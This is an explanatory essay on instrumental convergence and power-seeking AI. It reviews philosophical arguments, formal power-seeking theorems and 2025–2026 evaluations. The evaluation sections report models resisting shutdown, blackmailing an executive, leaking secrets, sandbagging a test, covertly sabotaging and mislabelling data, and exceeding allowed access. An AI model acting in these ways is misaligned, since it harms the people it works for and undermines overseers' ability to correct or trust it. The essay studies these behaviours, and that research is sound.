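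Better thinking leads to better decisions whatever the goal, and a program that improves the way it learns benefits for the rest of its existence. Omohundro expects a powerful system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its designers made it unwilling to alter its own code, it could build a second program to do the altered computations. But thinking uses resources, and Bostrom points out that an agent may prefer less intelligence if it has little use for more. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

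Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy, provided that developing it and learning to use it don't take more resources than it saves. Space, matter and energy are useful for almost any physical project. A superintelligence could also use them to think faster, store backups of itself or build defenses.

All of this applies only to an agent that reliably chooses what serves its goals. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems would become such agents. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles, using up time and energy without reaching a city it likes better. A system that searched itself for such flaws would remove them if the repair took few enough resources. Bostrom is more cautious about a related argument, in which a bookmaker exploits an agent's inconsistent beliefs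 by offering bets that together guarantee the agent a loss. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to make its beliefs consistent.

### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

Two thought experiments show how unrelated goals could lead to the same behavior. In the first, which Bostrom described in 2003, a superintelligence has only one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. No number is enough, so it has a use for every factory and every ton of metal, and eventually for the atoms in human bodies. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it also has reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom meant the example as a warning against building a superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe, not as a prediction that people would build this particular machine.

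Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He suggested that the AI might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers that would help it find a proof.

An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026, and the AI did not seize any resources to produce it. This is some evidence against the simplest reading of Minsky's story, in which a hard enough problem makes a machine dangerous. The AI did not need more compute than people had already provided. But the thesis applies only to agents that pursue a final goal of their own and would gain by taking more resources. Nobody has shown that the AI in this case wanted a proof for its own sake, and it very probably could not have taken over Earth's resources if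 it had tried. We would expect the same good behavior from a system that would never seize power and from one that is still too weak to do so.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Certain things, such as money or power, would help many agents achieve their goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
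3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only the third claim is strong enough to support an argument that AI would take over, and Thorstad uses himself as an example to show that it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it to some extent, since he wants to be paid for his work. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent can therefore refuse to get something at other people's expense even when it would be extremely useful. Whether an AI would refuse depends on what else it values, which nobody can infer from the usefulness of power alone.

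The step from the first claim to the second can fail too, even for an agent without scruples. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He also warns against defining power in a way that makes the first claim trivial. If power means the ability to get what one wants at no cost, everyone has a use for it in the same sense that everyone has a use for free birthday candles.

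### Desires picked at random

Gallow then uses decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to test how much of the second claim holds for an agent whose desires are unknown. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence named Sia. She gives a score to every way the whole future could go and chooses the option with the highest expected score, which is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Gallow assumes that her scores are set at random. Every future has the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and each score is independent of the others.

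Given any two options, such as seizing a power grid or leaving it alone, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some choices have more than an equal share of the probability, which Gallow calls a bias. He finds three biases, toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep her desires as they are, and choices that give her more choices later.

To see the bias against chance, suppose one option leads to a single certain outcome, while each of two others is a coin flip between two outcomes of its own. Averaging the random scores of two outcomes tends to cancel out the extremes, so a coin flip is less likely to have the highest expected score. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia takes the certain option about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%, which is not far from a third each.

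Gallow finds no bias toward survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. Sia can't easily predict what a cleverer version of herself would choose, so the bias against leaving things to chance might count against improving herself. In a one-off decision with three options, she has at least a 25% probability of picking any given one, even if that option is switching herself off.

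The bias toward having more choices may matter more than it seems, because staying alive and gathering resources often leave an agent with more choices. Gallow accepts that the three can overlap in particular decisions. The formal theorems on power-seeking start from a similar observation.

Random scores are also a poor model of the goals of any AI a company would build. With random scores, Sia might rate a future with a million paperclips very highly and an otherwise identical one with a million and one very poorly. Real goals usually give similar scores to similar futures, and customers pay for systems that get things done, which often takes time, energy and equipment. Gallow grants that training would probably make some desires more likely than others, but he sets this aside. His result is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence would be dangerous almost whatever it wanted,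 but it offers much less reassurance about systems that people train to finish large projects.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) starts from a given goal rather than from random desires. If the goal takes a month to achieve and people switch the agent off in the first week, the agent is less likely to succeed, so it has at least some reason to avoid shutdown. This is true whatever other agents might want. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

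### A moderate amount or a vast one

How much reason an agent has to gather resources also depends on its alternatives. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of a man named Brett. Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This doesn't make him likely to eat people, because he will rarely have to choose between the two. Similarly, almost any agent would do better by acquiring vast resources than by acquiring none, but it can usually acquire a moderate amount instead.

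The worrying claim is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to prefer vast resources to moderate ones. Sharadin thinks this is false. If someone wants to buy a stick of gum, a dollar is as good as a million, and if someone wants to belong to the middle class, a vast fortune would prevent that.

Open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, seem different because more hardware always means more digits. Sharadin replies that having resources is not the same as pursuing them. He would like to have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. Pursuing vast resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure can be more devastating. A machine that calculates pi in a data center might lose the data center if it tried to take over the power grid.

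Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can make them, then use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but a machine with no better use for its resources would keep checking and keep gathering resources for more checks. An upper limit on a goal therefore doesn't guarantee modest behavior. Still, the later checks are worth so little that even a slight disadvantage to checking would make the machine stop.

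### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject one of Bostrom's five means, goal preservation. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Someone who wants to be a concert pianist and never practices is means-irrational, but someone who stops practicing after they stop wanting to be a pianist is not.

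A natural reply is that agents can foresee some changes to their goals. Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make him want to kill. He is still a pacifist while he decides, and he can foresee that taking the pill would lead to deaths, so refusing it serves a goal he already has. This reply works for agents that consider a change of goals in advance and judge it as they would any other action. Sia does this, which helps explain why Gallow finds that she is biased toward keeping her desires.

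The timing problem is more convincing as an objection to the idea that rationality alone would keep a superintelligence's goals from changing. An agent could gradually lose a goal without considering whether to keep it, and without doing anything irrational. Developers might then find a bad goal easier to correct, but a good one could also be lost. Survival and resources would be useful in either case.

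### Why a superintelligence might not stop where people do

A superintelligence might lack the limits that restrain people, which gives supporters of the thesis a good answer to the examples of the bank, the gum and the billionaire. People get tired, grow old and run out of things to buy. They also live among others of roughly equal strength, who can band together against a thief. Gallow would not give up years of his life for a fortune, but a machine that could run a million copies of itself would not be short of time.

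Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still have reason to seek vast resources, even if it lacked the concern for status that leads people to accumulate much of their wealth. Advanced technology would make resources both more useful and much easier to get. By building and launching one self-replicating spacecraft, a superintelligence could gradually colonize a large part of the universe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to plan better for that planet and to defend it. Each addition might be worth very little and still justify the even smaller effort of acquiring it.

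Gallow objects that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that costs would be low for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires. For example, a machine that calculates pi might strongly prefer not to interrupt its calculations. This is possible, but if the machine wants to calculate as many digits as possible, it should accept a short interruption now to calculate far more later.

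The supporters' answer holds only under certain conditions, some of which Bostrom acknowledges. An agent might not gain from expanding if it lacks easy ways to gather resources or has competitors of similar power. Even an agent that would gain from expanding might not gain from attacking people. The answer makes the third claim plausible for a very capable agent that has a goal it can never finish and little concern for people. How many superintelligences would fit that description depends on how developers train them.

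### What limits on a goal would change

The table compares four machines that differ only in the limits on their goal.

| Goal | How long it has reason to survive | How much it has reason to gather |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, forever | Forever | As much as it can |
| Exactly 32 paperclips | Until it has made and checked them | Enough for 32, and some more for checking |
| As many paperclips as possible by midnight | Until midnight | As much as it can use by midnight |
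| As many paperclips as possible, but never by harming people | Forever, by harmless means | As much as it can without harming anyone |

An upper limit helps most when the machine also gives weight to something else, even slightly. Suppose the 32-paperclip machine values a correct batch at 1,000 points, is 99.9% sure it has one, and loses two points for stealing a factory. Using the factory to check the batch again would gain it at most one point on average, so it doesn't steal the factory. A machine that loses the same two points for stealing but gains one point for every paperclip, without limit, would steal the factory to make just three more.

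A deadline on an AI's goal reduces its incentive to seize power, because seizing power takes time. A machine that cares only about today's output gains nothing from a plan that produces results next year. This protection weakens as systems become faster and more capable, since they could do more before the deadline. Companies also want AI that can manage projects lasting months. Such a system might still have no long-term final goals, but its developers would have trained it to plan far ahead.

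Having several goals doesn't by itself make an agent safer. Omohundro mentions a robot that has to weigh playing chess against playing checkers. That robot would have at least as much use for stolen computers as one that plays only chess. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because some of his goals concern other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of their people. The more an AI could gain by harming people, the more weight it would have to give their welfare to refrain, and a superintelligence with an open-ended goal could gain an enormous amount.

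## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that survival and resources would be useful for almost any goal. Several researchers have since tried to prove something similar mathematically. The best-known paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), proves that in many simple environments, most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. Much of the dispute about the theorem is over what "most" means.

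### States, rewards and patience

The theorem describes an agent that moves between a finite number of *states*, such as the rooms of a building or the positions in a video game. In each state it chooses an *action*, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a *reward*, the number of points the agent collects for each time step it spends there. The full list of these numbers is the *reward function*, which represents the agent's final goal. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and always follows the best possible plan.

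Shutdown is also a state, and it can have a high reward. The reward measures how well a future in which the machine is off satisfies its goal, not what the machine experiences while off. If the goal is to keep a building quiet, that future might have a high reward.

A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 determines how patient the agent is. At 0.5, a reward loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose an agent can either shut down and receive 6 points a step forever, or spend one step crossing a corridor for no points and then receive 10 points a step forever. At 0.5, shutting down is worth 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 and crossing is worth 0 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 10, so the agent shuts down. At 0.9, the totals are 60 and 90, so the more patient agent crosses the corridor.

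Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best value the agent could attain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward of the best plan that starts in state s. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

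If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A room with doors to three permanent end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

### Counting reassignments

Now suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter that room and choose between end states A, B and C. Shutdown, A, B and C have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, and the agent is so patient that only the end state it reaches matters.

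There are 24 ways to assign four rewards to four end states. The agent shuts down only if shutdown has the 10, which happens in 6 of the 24 assignments because the other three rewards can be arranged in 6 ways. Continuing is best in the other 18, because the agent can reach three of the four end states by continuing.

To determine what holds for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and compare how many reassignments favor each choice. Their shutdown result applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. It assumes that shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, and that the agent can reach at least one other state where it could stay. Then, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favor ending up elsewhere as favor shutdown. With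 two or more alternatives to shutdown, some reward functions have strictly more reassignments that favor ending up elsewhere.

The three-to-one majority in the example is stronger than the general result, which guarantees only "at least as many". A related theorem covers agents with any degree of patience, but its condition is harder to meet. One action must give access to a part of the environment that contains a copy of everything the other action gives access to.

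The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other lasting situations by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's score.

The theorem is not true by definition, because the action that leads to more power isn't always the one most goals favor. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path leads to two end states, while a detour leads to the same two and a third. The detour offers more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is best only when the third end state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

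### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". But they say that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power, and that nobody yet formally understands when a power-seeking agent would disempower others.

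Thorstad argues that the theorem therefore supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. An agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is in a good position to achieve whatever goals it has, such as saving the whales. Keeping options open also doesn't clearly require disempowering people. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that doing so could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

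This objection is correct about what the theorem proves, but a machine that resisted shutdown would be dangerous even if it did not seek to rule anyone. Switching a system off is the obvious remedy if its goals turn out to be bad, and a machine that resists shutdown has some reason to weaken the people who keep trying to switch it off. In the worked example, the agent avoids shutdown by walking through a door. A real system might have to deceive or fight people, and whether it would do so depends on its chances of success and on how much weight its goals give to their welfare.

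Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains when one agent's power comes at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But if they want different toppings and won't defer, one person can get their way only if the others can't prevent it. The claim that a power-seeking machine would disempower people is therefore easier to defend if its goals conflict with theirs.

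### A model with resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already modeled directly how an agent takes resources. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's score is the sum of its scores for each region. The agent can spend resources in a region and sometimes extract more than it spends.

Suppose people live in one region and the agent doesn't care what happens there. If it can extract more resources from that region than it uses doing so, and the extra resources let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan includes taking them. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little. If the difference between the best and worst possible states of that region is worth 5 points to the agent, and the extracted resources would gain it 6 points elsewhere, it still takes them. If they would gain it only 4, the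 theorem doesn't determine what it will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of 0s and 1s, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, then use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. If it doesn't care about one region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of that region's digits. If it does care about the region, it turns the 0s there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one. The agent changes the region in both cases, so people who like a particular pattern of 0s and 1s there would lose it.

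One argument is that Earth would be worth exploiting even if an agent could find far more energy in space. Each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living things on it store about 100 million joules. An agent that wanted as much energy as possible would leave this behind only if collecting it used more energy than it provided.

The model gets from avoiding shutdown to taking resources only by assuming that the agent cares little or nothing about the people it takes them from. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier and longer version of his critique, that such a result is about how an agent makes trade-offs and depends little on instrumental convergence. This seems right. The theorem makes the trade-off precise, but we need a separate argument to establish how much weight a superintelligence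 would give to people.

The result also depends on the assumption that the agent scores each region separately and adds up the scores. An agent that wanted people to approve of what it did everywhere could not do this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that fully independent regions are unrealistic and that a real system could not find the best of all possible plans.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad's second challenge is that a trivial change to the environment can reverse Turner and colleagues' count. He replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network.

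Suppose Dreamland has five states, and the agent can stay in any of them. With A, B and C, that makes eight end states, so eight different rewards can be assigned in 40,320 ways. Five-eighths of those assignments put the highest reward in Dreamland.

| Alternative to A, B and C | Assignments in which the alternative is best |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Dreamland, with a different reward for each state | 25,200 of 40,320 (62.5%) |
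| Dreamland, with the same reward for all five states | 6 of 24 (25%) |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could easily remove the danger by offering it. If they reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states, they give up the method of counting states. The original argument counted A, B and C as three separate reasons to continue, whether or not the agent would care about the differences between them.

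The second reply is more plausible, because far more goals depend on whether the world is full of paperclips or forests than on how sheep are counted. But this is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without any such claim.

Tarsney defines power in a way that avoids this problem in some cases. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position, plus something else. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. An agent that can go anywhere, including Dreamland, has more power than one locked inside, however many states Dreamland contains. Survival usually gives an agent more power than shutdown, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get much the same result as if it were off.

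But real options rarely include each other so neatly. An agent that resists shutdown may lose its operators' trust, and then be unable to do some things it could otherwise have done. Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

Which of two options gives an agent more useful power can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half and leaves each of the others at one-sixth. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first option, because it can rule that outcome out, while the second would leave a one-sixth chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose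 the second option, because it gives a one-half chance of success instead of one-third.

This problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would give an agent reason to want that ability. Tarsney notes two exceptions, when the agent's prospects are already very good without it and when pursuing it has serious downsides. The theorems are therefore more informative about a superintelligence that could take over the world than about one that has to live among rivals. Even then, they show only that it would have a reason to want power, not that it would pursue power regardless of the downsides.

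### Whether training picks goals at random

Thorstad's third challenge is the most serious. Treating 18 out of 24 as the probability that the agent continues assumes that all 24 assignments are equally likely. If training made each of the six shutdown assignments ten times as likely as each of the others, the agent would shut down about 77% of the time. Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that some assignments may be more likely than others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

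Thorstad gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a man who enjoys robbery, but that doesn't mean the first man could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning the values rank a crime highest, yet he is no more likely to be a criminal.

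The example shows that counting reassignments can't replace knowledge of how an agent got its values. It is less reassuring about AI. Humans share an evolved psychology and usually a long upbringing, which together make such values rare, but people disagree about whether training makes them equally rare in a superintelligence.

Later theorems are meant to bring the result closer to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent finds the best plan. It shows that many less capable decision-makers have the same tendency if they are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing their goal can redirect their choices toward other outcomes. This answers the complaint that no real system plans perfectly, but not Thorstad's third challenge, because the result still depends on counting reassignments.

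Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address training directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Several goals can fit the same training, as with the agent that kept collecting shields, so they consider every goal that would have produced the behavior seen in training.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue but can't reach any state it visited in training. Its goal could assign any rewards to these new states without changing how it behaved in training, so the counting argument applies to them again. Suppose a patient agent can reach n states that it could keep returning to. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for each of these states in turn. Every goal that favors shutdown then corresponds to n different goals that favor continuing, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training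 avoid shutdown. With three such states the share is 3/4, as in the worked example, and with 99 it is 99%.

Some of this depends on how the model treats shutdown. Rewards are never negative, and the agent receives a reward for shutdown only once, while it can receive rewards for other states repeatedly. If some states could have negative rewards, the agent might shut down to avoid them.

Krakovna and Kramar make two other assumptions that matter more: that training picks at random among the goals that fit it, and that nothing the agent encountered in training recurs in the new situation. They list both as simplifications for future work to relax. Machine learning is useful because systems apply what they have learned to new situations. If developers trained a model to accept shutdown in thousands of varied cases, a goal that made it resist in the next case would still fit the training, but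 would be a strange one to learn.

The assumption about new situations is most plausible for a superintelligence's first real chance to take over, which developers can't rehearse convincingly. In that case, the theorem is a good reason not to treat good behavior in training as proof of safety. It can't be used to estimate how likely resistance is, because that depends on how trained models extend their goals to new situations.

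## Whether current models show these tendencies

Researchers have tested for instrumental convergence by checking whether language models avoid shutdown, protect their goals or gather resources, mostly in simulated workplaces. Many models do so in some situations, but the rates vary greatly between models and often fall sharply when the instructions are clearer.

### Decisions about the agent itself

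The broadest test, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), put 15 models from six developers through 142 simulated scenarios. In each, the model works as an agent with software tools, and a simulated human leaves it to make a decision that affects the agent itself. For example, an agent at a hospital pharmacy finds that its own dose checks are faulty, and that the safety report it should file will lead to its permanent deletion.

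The researchers counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent did anything to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. This happened in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the step the human needed never happened, often after the agent had promised to take it.

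The count includes mild behavior, such as objecting and then complying, or handing the decision back to the human. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back, which many employers would want. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and almost never acted covertly.

Agents resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when the decision was about giving up access or compute. They resisted shutdown at closer to the average rate. In the hand-written scenarios, agents blocked the step more often when it meant permanent deletion (24% of episodes) than when it meant only restrictions (12%).

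To find out what the agents were protecting, the researchers also compared scenarios in which the decision was the same but its consequences differed.

| Decision | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fail a knowledge test on purpose | 24% if a high score meant deletion | 5% if it changed nothing |
| Whether to mislabel data for training a lie detector | 21% if the detector would monitor the agent | 7% if it would monitor another agent or a person |
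| Whether to keep a memory it should delete | 54% if it held a clinic's only notes | 10% if it did not |
| Whether to shield a service from a cost cut | 51% if the service was the agent | 64% if it was an ordinary tool |

The first two comparisons suggest that agents sometimes act to protect themselves, but the other two show that this is easy to overstate. An agent that shields an ordinary tool from a budget cut isn't trying to survive, so some apparent self-preservation is probably reluctance to remove anything useful.

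### Sabotage and false labels

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for cases in which models act against the people they work for. In one scenario, a model works at a fictional AI company. Old messages show that it objected to an experiment out of concern for AI welfare, and that the project leader overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the model interfered without permission.

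Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models often interfered openly but never hid it in 200 runs. The researchers had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models. Gemini may also have been playing a role, since the messages had already presented it as a dissenter.

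A second experiment is relevant to whether models try to preserve goals. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the prompt said that the opposite label would have this effect, the rate on the same transcripts fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74% to 3%.

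In their written reasoning, the models sometimes mentioned protecting future versions of themselves and sometimes objected to making any AI more obedient to harmful requests. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label at all. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

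### GPT-6 Astra and its canceled successor

An agent can also gain power in small ways, by taking more access than its task allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September, describes several tests of this. In one, models worked on extremely hard hacking problems where a forbidden shortcut was available. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to use the shortcut in 55% of runs, while Astra never did.

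Astra did worse in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also used difficult hacking problems. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulations of outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Ambiguous instructions explain most of this behavior, but perhaps not all. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would suffer.

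OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra set up an automated helper and gave it much broader permissions than the job required. This behavior would be expected if access is useful for many goals, but the monitor found no sign of a larger plan. OpenAI attributes such behavior mainly to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

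Less than four weeks after publishing this report, OpenAI canceled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help.

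This description is too general to show whether the model was protecting itself, seeking power or taking shortcuts to finish its work. But it shows that alignment doesn't automatically improve with each new model and that tests can still catch a problem before release.

According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model its best aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, so it can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often.

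### The tests of 2025

Much of this work responds to two earlier studies. In one, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

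These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept the shutdown. When Palisade added that instruction, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate did not fall to 2% until Palisade told it that shutdown came before everything else.

Google DeepMind researchers then argued that the remaining resistance came from ambiguous instructions. Resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to survive.

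The other study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, produced more disturbing results. Sixteen models played an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often the models used the affair for blackmail. In a separate scenario, the company guaranteed that it would not replace the models, and Anthropic counted how often they still leaked secrets to a competitor that shared their assigned goal.

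| Model | Blackmail: replacement and a conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal. GPT-4.1 seems to have acted for the goal in its instructions, since the threat of replacement alone had no effect on it. Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way, because it still blackmailed 37% of the time when explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage. In a far-fetched variant, most of the ten models included were willing to cancel an emergency call and let the executive die.

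Anthropic designed the scenarios so that harm looked like the only way to succeed, and revised the prompts until two of its own models misbehaved. It suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation and bad reasoning about what the company needed. Anthropic later said the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to the news site Parameter. Circlo reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail anyone in this test, after Anthropic trained them on ethical guidelines and the reasons behind them. But Claude Haiku 5.5, one of these later models, still resisted in the *SurvAIval* tests, mostly by arguing and stalling.

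### Three explanations for the same behavior

A model that resists shutdown could be following instructions, because someone told it to finish a task and it can't if it is off. It could be playing a role. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and a prompt about a doomed AI with a secret to exploit resembles the start of one. Or the model could have a goal of its own that it couldn't achieve if shut down. In most of these scenarios, all three explanations predict the same action.

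Changing the scenario can help show why a model resists shutdown. If the model is only following instructions, it should stop resisting when clearly told to accept shutdown. If it is continuing a story, it should stop when the dramatic details are removed. If it has its own goal, it should keep resisting in both cases and stop only when resistance no longer serves that goal.

By this standard, Palisade's results look mostly like instruction-following. The false labels are better evidence of some other motive, because the models were told to label correctly, the scenario gave them little reason to role-play, and their answers changed when only the consequence changed. But the models were defending their ethical values, and their own survival was not at stake. The knowledge test in *SurvAIval* does suggest a concern with survival, although a model playing an AI that fears deletion would also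 fail the test on purpose.

Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a convincing character has goals too. It isn't reassuring by itself, since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that is only playing a character can do real harm once it has tools. The difference between playing a character and having goals of its own matters more for predicting a takeover, which would probably require a system to pursue the same end through many situations, most of which would not resemble a story about a rebellious AI.

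The evidence for such a goal would be strong if a model pursued the same end in unrelated settings and by different means, even when this interfered with its assigned work, and no prompt suggested that end. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest in some respects, because its high rate in *SurvAIval* hardly changed when the researchers removed any one of the pressures toward self-preservation. But every scenario presented it with a decision about its own future.

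### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He disputes the further inference that future models will resist when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He gives four reasons why Palisade's study does little to support it:

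- Nothing in the task would have caused significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4.
- DeepMind made the resistance disappear by clarifying the instructions further.

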